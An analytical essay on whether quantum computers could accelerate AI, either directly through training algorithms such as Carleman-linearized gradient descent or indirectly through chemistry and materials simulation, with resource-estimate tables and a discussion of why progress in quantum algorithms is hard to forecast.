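Quantum computers overtake classical ones at smaller problem sizes when the classical running time grows exponentially. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that simulating a chain of 100 quantum particles would take about two hours on 370,000 physical qubits, compared with about 100 years for a leading classical method. To speed up AI training this much, someone would have to find an exponential quantum speedup for training.

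### Turning training into linear equations

*The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for a quantum algorithm that would replace the whole training loop. Such an algorithm might carry out all the training iterations in superposition, instead of adjusting the model many times in sequence. None of the methods surveyed in the paper did this. *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that comes close. The method represents the entire course of training as one huge system of linear equations, which a quantum computer then solves.

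Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time, so it behaves like a differential equation, which describes how quantities change over time. For a neural network this equation is nonlinear, so quantum linear solvers can't solve it directly. Liu and colleagues convert it to a linear one using Carleman linearization, a technique from the 1930s.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $u$, and each training step changes it to $0.5u+0.1u^2$. If the square gets its own name, $v=u^2$, the rule becomes $0.5u+0.1v$, which is linear. But $v$ now needs a rule too. Squaring the rule for $u$ gives

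$$0.25u^2+0.1u^3+0.01u^4$$

so $u^3$ and $u^4$ need their own names as well, and the list never ends. In practice one has to cut it off. Keeping only $u$ and $v$ leaves the approximate rule that $v$ becomes $0.25v$.

Whether this works depends on whether the errors die out. The table starts from $u=1$ and compares the exact values with the linear approximation, first for this rule and then for one in which $u$ grows:

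| Step | $0.5u+0.1u^2$, exact | Linear version | $1.1u+0.1u^2$, exact | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 0.336 | 0.325 | 1.464 | 1.441 |
| 3 | 0.179 | 0.169 | 1.825 | 1.732 |
| 4 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 2.340 | 2.082 |

Under the first rule, the error shrinks after step 2, while under the second it roughly triples or quadruples at each step. Systems like the first are called dissipative. Training is fully dissipative if the model's error curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, and the learning rate is small enough.

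With $n$ parameters, the new variables are products of two parameters, three parameters and so on. Stopping at products of three gives $n+n^2+n^3$ variables for every training step. For 7 million parameters and 100 steps, that is about $3.5\times10^{22}$ variables, but a quantum computer can hold them as the amplitudes of 75 qubits. Liu and colleagues prove that if training is fully dissipative, the running time grows in proportion to the number of steps and only with a power of $\log n$. If training is almost dissipative, the running time grows with the square of the number of steps.

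The proof also requires sparsity in three places. Each parameter's update must depend on only a few terms, so that the matrix has few nonzero entries per row. Only a few of the starting weights can be nonzero, because loading many would require a quantum memory. Only a few of the final weights can be nonzero, because reading out many would take too long. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest training a network on a classical computer at first, then deleting most of its weights before continuing the training on a quantum computer.

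To test whether real training is dissipative, the researchers used an image classifier with 7 million parameters and kept only the largest 10 percent of its weights. They did not run the quantum algorithm. Their estimate of the linearization error fell at first and then grew exponentially, so they propose reading out the weights every 100 steps and loading them again. The classifier lost accuracy each time. The estimate also ignores all directions in which the error surface is nearly flat, and these are extremely common. For a larger network, with 103 million parameters, they checked only the state right after deleting the weights. These results are some evidence that the method might work for short stretches of training, but they fall well short of showing that real networks meet the theorem's conditions.

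Other proposals have similar limits. *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model to make it harder to fool. The extended method also assumes sparsity and stability, and the researchers tested it on a classifier with 60 parameters. The review *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 algorithm by Alexander Zlokapa and colleagues for extremely wide networks, whose training is almost linear. This algorithm also needs an efficient way to load the data and read out the result.

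### What the whole procedure would cost

*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long Liu and colleagues' method would take from start to finish. The example is a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with a varying number of parameters. The estimate covers one stretch of 100 training steps, with 2,048 images per step, and keeps products of up to three parameters. In the main scenario, only 100 weights are nonzero, however large the model is.

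Their hardware assumptions strongly favour the quantum computer. They assume that each T gate takes 10 nanoseconds, 17,000 times faster than Babbush and colleagues' estimate for a Toffoli gate, and that the special qubits it needs are always ready. They also assume that the classical computer does only a billion operations per second, whereas an A100 can do up to 312 trillion.

These values and the formula for the quantum solver come from *Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms* (Tu, Dubynskyi and colleagues, 2025). For general linear systems, Tu and colleagues found a crossover at between $2^{33}$ and $2^{48}$ equations, after about ten days, not counting loading and readout. But ten days at a billion operations per second is about $10^{15}$ operations, which an A100 could do in seconds at peak speed, although fetching the data from memory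 would slow it down a lot. They estimated that the quantum computer would use $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ joules, at least 20,000 times the energy used by the classical processor in their comparison.

Wolf and colleagues added the missing costs one at a time:

| What they compared | Crossover model size | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the quantum solver, against a classical solver for the same equations | About 1,000 parameters | About $10^9$ seconds |
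| The same, with loading and readout | About 1 million | About $10^{19}$ seconds |
| The whole procedure, against ordinary training | About $10^{21}$ | Over $10^{20}$ seconds |

The first two comparisons favor the quantum computer, because nobody would train a network by solving these enormous equations classically. Even so, the first crossover comes after more than 30 years, and the last after more than 200 times the age of the universe. The paper's summary gives looser figures for the last crossover, more than $10^{20}$ parameters and more than $10^{19}$ seconds.

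Putting a trillion parameters into their formulas shows where the time goes:

| Stage | Operations | Time on the assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the gradient once, classically | $1.8\times10^{18}$ | 58 years |
| Running the quantum solver once, including queries to the matrix | About $10^{18}$ T gates | Nearly 400 years |
| Repeating the run 10 billion times to read out 100 weights | About $10^{28}$ T gates | About 4 trillion years |
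| Ordinary training for 100 steps, for comparison | $1.8\times10^{20}$ | 5,800 years |

Ten thousand A100s running at peak speed could do the ordinary training in about a minute. Even a single run on the quantum computer is out of reach, because it needs about a million trillion operations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes the hope of broad practical advantage from machines that can perform between a billion and a trillion.

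Readout takes so long because each measurement destroys the state. If $r$ weights are nonzero and the permitted error is $\varepsilon$, the readout method needs about $r^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs, which is 10 billion for 100 nonzero weights and an error of 1 percent. The matrix also becomes denser as $r$ grows, so the time per run grows as $r^2$ and the total time as $r^5$. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero, as in Liu and colleagues' test, the quantum method never overtakes ordinary training at any model size. If $r$ is a fixed power of the number of parameters, the quantum method can overtake only if that power is less than one fifth, which for a trillion parameters means fewer than about 250 nonzero weights. Ordinary training returns all trillion weights, so the two methods don't produce comparable models.

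### What would have to improve

Wolf and colleagues used an older quantum solver because it is the only one with a published estimate for error-corrected hardware. Newer solvers should cut the number of steps in this example by a factor of about 400,000, ignoring constant factors. A readout method whose number of runs grew in proportion to $r$ instead of $r^3$ would cut the running time by another factor of 10,000. Even with both improvements and 10-nanosecond gates, the trillion-parameter example would take roughly 800 years.

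The procedure also needs one full classical gradient for each stretch of 100 steps, while ordinary training needs 100, so even an instant quantum solver could make training at most 100 times faster. Longer stretches would raise this limit, but the solver's running time grows with the square of their length, and the linearization error may become too large. The real limit is probably lower, because the equations also contain second and higher derivatives, and Wolf and colleagues do not count the work of calculating them. A quantum computer could avoid this work if a short formula generated all the coefficients, but no such formula is known for ordinary neural networks.

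Their estimate leaves out several other quantum overheads, including failed solver runs and measurements that return an earlier training step instead of the last one. They also assume that training is fully dissipative, which they call an unnatural requirement for typical neural networks.

They suggest that parallel computing could drastically shorten the crossover times, but only parallel quantum computing would do this. With 100 nonzero weights, the quantum running time hardly depends on the size of the model, so if the classical computer becomes a billion times faster, the crossover moves to a model about a billion times larger and still takes over $10^{20}$ seconds. To shorten that time, engineers would have to spread the quantum runs over many machines. This is possible in principle because the 10 billion runs are independent, but it would take an enormous number of quantum computers.

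### A moving target

Any quantum method also has to beat the classical computers and algorithms of its own time. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the classical computers in a comparison sped up at that rate, the break-even time for a quadratic speedup would grow equally fast, and quantum gates would have to roughly double in speed every year to keep it constant. Much of the growth in training computation came from higher spending, though, and a successful quantum computer could attract money too.

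Better algorithms are harder to compete with because they reduce the computation needed for a given result. In another 2024 study, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If this continued from 2026 to 2033, the target year of DARPA's benchmarking programme, the same performance would take about 1,400 times less computation. At this rate, a hundredfold quantum speedup would equal about four and a half years of progress, which would certainly be a material acceleration. But a speedup that works only with older training methods may be useless by 2033.

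Gabor and colleagues started from the same growth in demand, citing an estimate that the computation behind AI breakthroughs was doubling every 3.5 months, much faster than chips were improving. As a result, they thought, progress could slow, research could become exponentially more expensive, people could find more efficient algorithms, or new sources of computing power could appear. They argued that specialised classical chips can't provide an exponential speedup, but quantum computers might.

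This mixes up two meanings of "exponential". An exponential quantum speedup means that the running time for one particular problem grows much more slowly with the size of the input. It doesn't give AI developers exponentially growing computing power for whatever they want to run. Spending and better algorithms have kept AI progressing since 2020 without help from quantum computers. Gabor and colleagues were more cautious about the training loop itself, and warned that the need to process large amounts of data might prevent anyone from replacing it.

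### Is a quantum speedup just extra compute?

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, argued that one can treat a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator", and expected it to have the same effect as extra computing power. Their reason was that quantum computing had helped to solve problems people had already defined precisely, but they knew of no case in which it had shown how to define a new one. The paper is mainly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, but it applies the same argument to AI capabilities. Sevilla and Moreno worried that a speedup might make practical some algorithms that were previously too slow, and that these could be more opaque or less safe.

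If they are right, we can forecast the effect on AI by asking how much classical computing each future quantum algorithm would replace, and at what price, without guessing what the algorithm will look like. So far, the answer for training large models is that quantum algorithms would replace none. This weakens Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument that the contribution is hard to predict because insights are hard to predict, although a large enough surprise could still change the answer.

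The analogy is too generous to quantum computers in one respect, because a company can use extra chips for almost any program, which isn't true of a quantum computer. Sevilla and Moreno also acknowledge that quantum computing has occasionally inspired new algorithmic strategies. Tang's classical recommendation algorithm, for example, grew out of a quantum one.

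## Could simulating chemistry and materials help AI indirectly?

Quantum computers might also help AI indirectly, by helping people find better materials for chips, memory, cooling or power supplies. Simulating molecules and materials is the best-supported use of quantum computers. But simulation is only the first step towards a better chip, and the later steps have historically taken a decade or more. Classical methods also keep solving problems that people thought would need a quantum computer.

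### Why simulation suits a quantum computer

Each orbital in a molecule can hold two electrons of opposite spin. A quantum computer can use one qubit for each of the two places in each orbital, set to 1 if an electron is there and 0 if not. The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A common model of FeMoco has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, so it needs 152 qubits.

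Those qubits have $2^{152}$, or about $6\times10^{45}$, amplitudes. Most belong to states with the wrong number of electrons or the wrong spin, but about $4\times10^{35}$ remain. Storing these at 16 bytes each would take far more than all the computer storage in the world. Adding one orbital takes only two more qubits but multiplies the total number of amplitudes by four.

A quantum computer can simulate a molecule without listing these amplitudes. Over a time $t$, the molecule's state changes by $e^{-iHt}$, where $H$ describes the energies of the electrons and their interactions. The computer applies the same change to its qubits through a sequence of gates. The molecule's possible energies are the eigenvalues of $H$, so the computer can then measure the energy with phase estimation, which also labels eigenvalues in the algorithm for linear equations. Chemists mostly want the lowest possible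 energy, the ground-state energy, because differences between ground-state energies largely determine which reactions happen and how fast.

Simulating chemistry and materials largely avoids the loading and readout problems of quantum machine learning. For example, about four million numbers describe the FeMoco model, and the answer is a single number. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, by three Google researchers (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), lists quantum simulation among the few applications worked out almost to the point of use, along with code-breaking and the curve-fitting problem that DQI solves.

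However, nobody has shown that quantum computers have an exponential advantage for ground-state energies in general. The user has to supply a starting state, and the chance that a run finds the ground state equals the squared overlap between the two. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simplest starting state for FeMoco has a squared overlap of 45 percent with the best approximation to the ground state in one set of orbitals, but 5 percent in another. At those rates, finding the ground state would take an average of about two runs with the first set and about twenty with the second.

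### What one molecule would take

The estimated number of gates needed to simulate FeMoco has fallen by a factor of roughly three million. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) compares an early method, which needed about $10^{15}$ gates for a smaller, 54-orbital model, with a newer one by Guang Hao Low and colleagues, which needs $3.4\times10^8$ gates but about ten times as many logical qubits.

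For the 76-orbital model, *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) reports that Low's method needs 1,459 logical qubits and about a billion Toffoli gates. Low and colleagues estimate that this would take 8.6 hours on 4.5 million physical qubits. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reproduces these figures to within 3 percent and cuts the estimated time to 7.8 hours.

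Cat qubits might need far less hardware. They store information in microwave oscillations in a way that makes bit flips very rare, so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct phase flips. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) estimate that 7,462 cat qubits could simulate the 76-orbital model in 3.3 days. They work for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits. Their estimate assumes a bit-flip rate of about one in $10^{16}$. For the 54-orbital model, raising this rate to one in $10^{11}$ increases the estimate from 6,808 qubits to about 12,000.

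Cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down many medicines, is about as demanding to simulate. Koh and colleagues estimate that it would take 21 hours on a trapped-ion quantum computer with 14.8 million physical qubits. According to CIOL, AI agents at Google DeepMind have since cut the computing resources needed for a P450 simulation by a factor of 2.5.

Calculating one energy is far from enough to understand an enzyme. *How will quantum computers provide an industrially relevant computational advantage* (2020) notes that small models of FeMoco omit the surrounding protein and many interactions between electrons. Chemists may also need energies for tens or hundreds of arrangements of the atoms to follow a reaction. At 8.6 hours per energy, a hundred arrangements would take about five weeks.

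### Classical chemistry keeps catching up

In 2018, *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase* reported that classical computers could handle the 54-orbital model of FeMoco with modest resources, because the model left out much of what makes FeMoco difficult to simulate. The paper proposed a 76-orbital model instead. As late as January 2025, *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* called conventional methods inadequate for FeMoco.

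A year later, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the ground-state energy of the 76-orbital model to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for useful predictions. They found that the main difficulty was ranking many competing states, each fairly simple. They started from 78,750 arrangements of the electrons and discarded most of them using increasingly accurate methods. Two independent methods then gave energies 0.6 kilocalories per mole apart.

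The most computationally demanding steps took about 2.8 million processor-core hours, or under a minute on the Frontier supercomputer at full speed. However, both methods extrapolate from less accurate calculations, and the error has no proven limit. Zhai and colleagues estimate that reaching this accuracy without extrapolation would take Frontier about 23 hours, longer than the estimated time for a quantum computer.

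Koh and colleagues compared prices instead of speeds. The hourly price at which a quantum computer breaks even is

$$\frac{\text{classical core-hours}\times\text{price per core-hour}}{\text{quantum hours}}$$

Assuming a cloud price of about 4 cents per core-hour and a quantum running time of 33 hours for FeMoco, a quantum computer would break even with Zhai and colleagues' 2.8 million core-hour calculation at about \$3,500 an hour. Without extrapolation, the classical calculation would need about 4 billion core-hours, and the break-even price would rise to about \$5 million an hour. The case for using a quantum computer for FeMoco therefore depends almost entirely on whether one trusts the extrapolation.

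Using their own classical method, Koh and colleagues estimate the break-even price for FeMoco at \$721 to \$12,114. For the six other systems they studied, including P450, it was never above \$1,388. They compare these figures with \$7,000 an hour, the current price of a machine with 36 qubits. The comparison is very generous to quantum computing, since a machine with millions of qubits would presumably cost much more.

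Classical results can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Koh and colleagues found that some published P450 energies were too high by up to 20 times the usual accuracy standard, because a standard method had reached the wrong state but appeared to have converged. A quantum computer might not have caught the error, because starting from that wrong state would have made it more than ten billion times less likely to find the ground state.

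### From a simulation to a better AI model

FeMoco and P450 have little to do with computing. OECD's *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI* suggests that combining quantum computing with AI may speed up the discovery of materials in general, but gives no evidence on how long a discovery would take to become a product.

A more relevant example is photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which chipmakers print circuit patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which knocks electrons out of the coating. These electrons scatter and blur the pattern, which limits how small transistors can get. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (Kharazi, Fomichev and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the quantum computing company Xanadu and from Mitsubishi Chemical, proposes two calculations for one photoresist molecule: how strongly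 the molecule absorbs the light, and the energies of the electrons it ejects.

The running times below assume that each gate takes 25 microseconds, in line with typical assumptions for superconducting machines in *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025).

| Calculation | Logical qubits | Gates per run | Time per run | Runs | Total time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
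| Absorption, 22 orbitals | 148 | $3.9\times10^9$ | 27 hours | About 860 | 2.7 years |
| Absorption, 50 orbitals | 204 | $4.7\times10^{10}$ | 13 days | About 860 | 32 years |
| Electron energies | Several thousand | At least $10^{14}$ | At least 79 years | About 10,000 | At least 790,000 years |

The absorption calculation may become practical because several machines could share the runs. The electron energies matter more for predicting blur, but a single run of that calculation takes far too long. Even with both results, engineers would need a classical model to extend them from one molecule to a whole layer of photoresist. Experimenters have already measured the electrons ejected from this molecule, so simulation would be most useful for molecules that nobody has made yet.

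Solid materials are generally harder to simulate than molecules. *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (2025) collected 80 estimates of the resources needed to simulate materials and related physics, starting at about 100 qubits and a million gates. But the lowest estimates are for simplified models of magnets and electrons. McArdle and colleagues give a typical figure of 14 years on 2.8 billion physical qubits to calculate the ground-state energy of a realistic material.

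Searching for new materials directly on a quantum computer takes even longer. *Quantum Material Generation via Coherent Hamiltonian Search* (2026) estimates that rediscovering the crystal structure of lithium hydride, a very simple compound, would take about $10^{14}$ sequential Toffoli gates, or 79 years at the same speed. Finding an exotic magnet that might be useful for building quantum computers would take about $10^{26}$ gates, or thousands of times the age of the universe.

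If a simulation identifies a better material, chipmakers still have to produce it in very pure form and fit it into a process with hundreds of other steps. They began using hafnium-based insulators in large volumes in 2007, after about a decade of research into replacements for silicon dioxide. Extreme ultraviolet printing took more than three decades to get from a demonstration by Japanese researchers in the mid-1980s to mass production around 2019. Better simulations might prevent some failed experiments, but chipmakers would still have to build the factories.

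The next step is turning a better material into cheaper computing. The chipmaker TSMC says its 2-nanometre process uses 25 to 30 percent less power than the previous generation at the same speed. That gain came from many changes at once, so a better photoresist would probably contribute only a small part of such a gain.

Materials that save electricity can reduce the cost of developing AI only slightly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy accounts for 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a leading AI model. If the cost of a given capability halves every year, free electricity would bring that capability forward by at most about five weeks. The benefit could be larger where a shortage of power, rather than its price, prevents companies from building data centres.

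The last step, from cheaper computing to better models, is the quickest and has the strongest evidence. Larger training runs have improved language models fairly predictably, and developers released models trained on Nvidia's H100 chips within about a year and a half of the first deliveries in late 2022. Manufacturing is therefore the main delay. If a suitable quantum computer arrived around 2030 and a new material then took ten years to reach mass production, AI developers would benefit in the 2040s.

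### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Quantum computers could also generate data for training classical AI models of molecules and materials. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that this will be quantum computing's first contribution to AI with a real-world impact. A quantum computer would calculate accurate results for a limited number of difficult cases, and the classical model would learn from them to predict results for similar cases.

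There is some theoretical support for this. Researchers have proved that, for certain families of quantum systems, even simple classical models can make good predictions once they have training data, although a classical computer would probably find it very hard to calculate the answers without that data. The quantum computer is then needed only to produce the training data.

Fully describing a quantum state would take exponentially many measurements, but a method called classical shadows can estimate many simple properties from the same set of measurements. Each run measures every qubit in one of three ways, chosen at random. If a property depends on measuring two qubits in particular ways, about one run in nine provides useful data for it. So 9,000 runs provide about 1,000 useful results for every such property, however many pairs of qubits there are. For a property that depends on 50 qubits,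 only about one run in $7\times10^{23}$ provides useful data.

Collecting these data could still be slow. If each run took 8.6 hours to prepare FeMoco's ground state, 9,000 runs would take nearly nine years on one machine. One successful run can be enough to calculate an energy, but a machine could produce only about 1,000 energies a year for systems as difficult as FeMoco.

By comparison, Meta and its partners released a data set in 2025 with over 100 million classical calculations on molecules, using density functional theory, a fast approximation that often works well. Quantum data would therefore probably supplement classical data. Developers could train a model on millions of approximate results and then use a few thousand accurate ones to correct its errors.

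Classical machine learning may solve many of these problems before large quantum computers exist. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned mainly from structures that experimenters had determined, without needing quantum simulations. Neural networks can also approximate a ground state, the quantum state with the lowest energy, without any training data. The network outputs an amplitude for each arrangement of the electrons, and a training program adjusts the network to lower the energy. Because no state can have less energy than the ground state, a lower energy is always closer to the ground state's energy.

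The usual reply is that these methods struggle with strongly correlated systems, in which one cannot treat each electron as moving in the average field of the others. Density functional theory is often unreliable for such systems, and a model trained on its results tends to learn the same errors. Tomašev and colleagues write that training neural networks to represent large, strongly correlated systems is still very hard. Accurate quantum data would be most valuable for these systems.

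This is a good argument for trying quantum data, but it's unclear how many important materials it applies to. FeMoco was a leading example of a strongly correlated molecule, and classical methods made great progress on it once Zhai and colleagues understood its structure better. They now see a way to combine accurate classical calculations with machine learning to study how the enzyme works. Materials for AI hardware could include harder cases, but nobody has identified one for which quantum data would clearly lead to a better chip.

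## Why are breakthroughs in quantum algorithms hard to forecast?

Nobody can say when the next important quantum algorithm will appear, because large speedups depend on special patterns in a problem and there is no general method for finding them. Since 1994, experts have sometimes overestimated progress and sometimes underestimated it. Gradual progress is easier to forecast. Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break common encryption have fallen fairly steadily since 2012, although nobody could have named in advance the ideas that lowered them. Researchers can also calculate how large a speedup AI training would need without knowing how the algorithm would work. Muehlhauser and Salamon were right that insights are unpredictable, but how much quantum algorithms will contribute to AI is easier to predict than the insights themselves.

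### The argument, step by step

The footnote compresses an argument of four steps:

1. A large quantum speedup requires a problem with the right kind of structure.
2. Nobody has a general method for finding that structure.
3. Discoveries therefore come irregularly.
4. So it is hard to predict what quantum computing will contribute to AI.

The need for structure is well supported for problems that don't involve quantum physics. In a November 2024 panel discussion, reported in *Future of Quantum Computing* (Aaronson, Childs and colleagues, 2025), Andrew Childs said that researchers don't understand well which structures a quantum computer can exploit. Aaronson added that simulating quantum systems is easier in this respect, because those problems already have the structure of quantum mechanics.

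Aram Harrow, another panellist, suggested that quantum algorithms may seem to need structure only because the proofs do. Without large quantum computers, researchers mostly trust algorithms that they can prove correct. Gradient descent works on neural networks far beyond anything people can prove about it, and there may be quantum algorithms that do the same. But classical computers can test quantum algorithms only on small or restricted cases, as *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) points out. If Harrow is right, many discoveries may come in a burst once people have large quantum computers to experiment on.

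There is clearly no general method for designing quantum algorithms. Shor (2005), in *Progress in quantum algorithms*, wrote that even for ordinary computers, matching a technique to a problem is "more of an art than a science". The 2023 survey *Quantum algorithms*, by Alexander Dalzell and colleagues, accordingly goes through possible applications one at a time.

The closest thing to a general theory is the hidden subgroup problem, which covers both Simon's problem and factoring. In 1997 three researchers proved that a quantum computer can always solve it with few queries. But 22 years later, Aaronson noted in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that people had fast algorithms for only a tiny share of the harder "non-abelian" cases, in which the order of operations matters. In the remaining cases, the queries provide enough information to determine the answer, but nobody knows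 how to extract it quickly.

Demand for a quantum algorithm doesn't help much in forecasting one either. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025) argues that starting from an industrial problem and trying to invent a quantum algorithm for it is rarely fruitful. It recommends starting from a known quantum algorithm and looking for problems that fit. If that is right, AI companies can't simply buy a training speedup the way they can buy more chips.

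### Few algorithms, or few that people can find?

*Why Haven't More Quantum Algorithms Been Found?* (Shor, 2003) gives two possible explanations. Quantum computers may be so unlike classical ones that people's intuitions and techniques fail. Or quantum computers may offer a large speedup on relatively few problems, and researchers may already have found most of the important techniques. Shor had left the question open in his lecture notes, *Introduction to Quantum Algorithms* (Shor, 2000), and in 2005 he wrote that it appeared impossible to tell which explanation was true.

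These two explanations have opposite consequences for forecasting. If many useful algorithms exist but are hard to find, a breakthrough could come in any year, whereas if hardly any remain, it is easy to predict that few breakthroughs will come. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument depends on the first explanation, or at least on real uncertainty between the two.

Discoveries since 2003 count against the most pessimistic version of the second explanation, that no important kinds of quantum algorithm remain to be found. Shor knew of three classes at the time, based on finding periods, on Grover's search and on simulating physics. DQI, Google's optimisation algorithm, does not fit well into any of them. Babbush and colleagues list 15 problems, developed from six starting ideas, for which one can generate many hard examples and a quantum computer has a better than quadratic speedup on typical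 ones.

None of the 15 is a step in training a neural network. The closest are finding a weak signal in a large array of random numbers, finding communities in a network, and learning a simple rule from noisy examples. All three have fourth-power speedups and use artificial data.

### A record of surprises

Before 1994, the only known quantum speedups were for simulating physics and for puzzles that theorists had made up, such as Deutsch's. Shor's factoring algorithm that year gave the first speedup for a problem that computer scientists already considered important, and many people expected more to follow. Grover's search algorithm came in 1996, and then progress slowed. Robinson (2003) reported in *Emerging Insights on Limitations of Quantum Computing Shape Quest for Fast Algorithms* that the hopes of 1994 had not come true after eight years. One reader, replying to the blog post *Shor's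 Legacy* (2005), compared research on algorithms to an Easter egg hunt.

In 2003, Shor suggested looking for quantum speedups on problems that classical computers already solve efficiently. He thought this could yield new techniques, but only polynomial speedups. Solving linear equations is such a problem, and in 2008 Harrow and his colleagues found an exponential speedup by having the algorithm produce the solution as a quantum state instead of a list of numbers. Shor's reasoning was correct for the usual version of the task, but a forecast based on it would have missed this speedup.

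Ten years later, a surprise favored classical algorithms, when Tang dequantized the quantum recommendation algorithm after trying to show that it couldn't be done. *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing* (2026) calls dequantization a recurring "cat-and-mouse" game between designers of quantum and classical algorithms. Forecasters therefore have to predict progress in both kinds of algorithm, since a classical discovery can erase a quantum algorithm's advantage.

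Researchers improved the circuits for Shor's factoring algorithm for almost 30 years, but the number of gates still grew roughly as $n^2$ for an $n$-bit number. In August 2023, Oded Regev of New York University unexpectedly reduced this to about $n^{3/2}$ per run. For a 2,048-bit number, ignoring constant factors, each run needs about 45 times fewer gates, but the user needs about 45 runs. The leading estimates of the resources needed to break codes still use versions of Shor's algorithm, so Regev's improvement has had little practical effect.

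On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Cryptographers had expected these problems to resist quantum computers, and two years earlier the US government had chosen lattice-based encryption to replace RSA. Eight days after the announcement, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error, which Chen could not repair.

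A flawed proof can convince experts for a while. In 2019, two mathematicians claimed to have proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson expected the result to hold up, worked through the whole paper and called the proof "great". The mathematicians later retracted it because of an apparently fatal flaw.

The failure of Chen's attack doesn't show that lattice encryption is safe. Babbush and colleagues warn that only a few people know enough about both quantum algorithms and cryptography to look for attacks, and only a small fraction of them are doing so. Shor named finding short lattice vectors as a target in 2003. Two decades without a successful attack are some evidence that none exists, but the small number of researchers looking weakens that evidence.

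Before DQI appeared in August 2024, most hopes for optimisation rested on Grover-type speedups and on heuristics whose advantage nobody could prove. Aaronson was excited by DQI, but said on the panel three months later that researchers had not matched Shor's and Grover's breakthroughs in 30 years. He added that this might be an unfair standard, since those two algorithms may have been the easiest to find.

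Most of these discoveries have precursors that are clear in hindsight but would have been hard to recognise in advance. Shor built on Simon's algorithm. DQI resembles earlier work by Yamakawa and Zhandry, as well as a quantum step that Regev used to analyse lattice encryption in 2005. Babbush and colleagues call adapting an existing speedup to a new kind of problem a "reliable engine" of discovery. But to foresee DQI from Regev's work, a forecaster in 2005 would have had to notice that a tool for proving encryption secure would help with optimisation 19 years later.

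### Code-breaking estimates fall more steadily

Improvements to an existing algorithm follow a smoother course. The best-documented example is the size of a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption based on a number with 2,048 bits. A 2012 estimate put it at about a billion physical qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced this to 20 million, and in 2025 Gidney reduced it to under a million. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, describe how the designs changed:

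| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | About 6,200 | 2.7 billion | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | 1,435 | 6.4 billion | Under 1 million | Under a week |

Both estimates assume a flat grid of qubits, a gate error rate of 0.1 percent and one round of error checks per microsecond, so the reduction comes from better methods, not more optimistic assumptions about hardware. Gidney used a 2024 idea from three French cryptographers, who replaced arithmetic on one huge number with approximate arithmetic on remainders after division by thousands of small primes. He also stored idle logical qubits more densely and prepared the special states that T gates need with fewer resources.

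The improvement is smaller than the fall in the number of qubits suggests. The 2025 machine has at least 20 times fewer qubits, but it may need about 20 times as long and uses more than twice as many Toffoli gates. This is still real progress because a smaller machine is much easier to build, but part of the reduction in qubits comes from letting the machine run for longer.

A simple extrapolation would have worked well here. The estimated number of qubits fell 50-fold between 2012 and 2019. Continuing at the same rate for six more years gives about 700,000 qubits in 2025, close to Gidney's figure of just under a million. The trend rests on only two estimates, and the match may be partly luck. Still, a forecaster could have got the number roughly right without foreseeing any of the ideas behind it. The same was true of chess programs, Muehlhauser and Salamon's example for classical algorithms.

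The 2026 figures are harder to compare because the assumptions changed. In February the company Iceberg Quantum published an estimate of under 100,000 physical qubits for RSA-2048, which relies on newer error-correcting codes that connect distant qubits. Li and colleagues report that a design by Sharma and Lau needs 1,806 logical qubits and 2.55 billion Toffoli gates. That is fewer gates than in the 2019 estimate, with less than a third of the logical qubits. The design does this by letting several primes share each table look-up.

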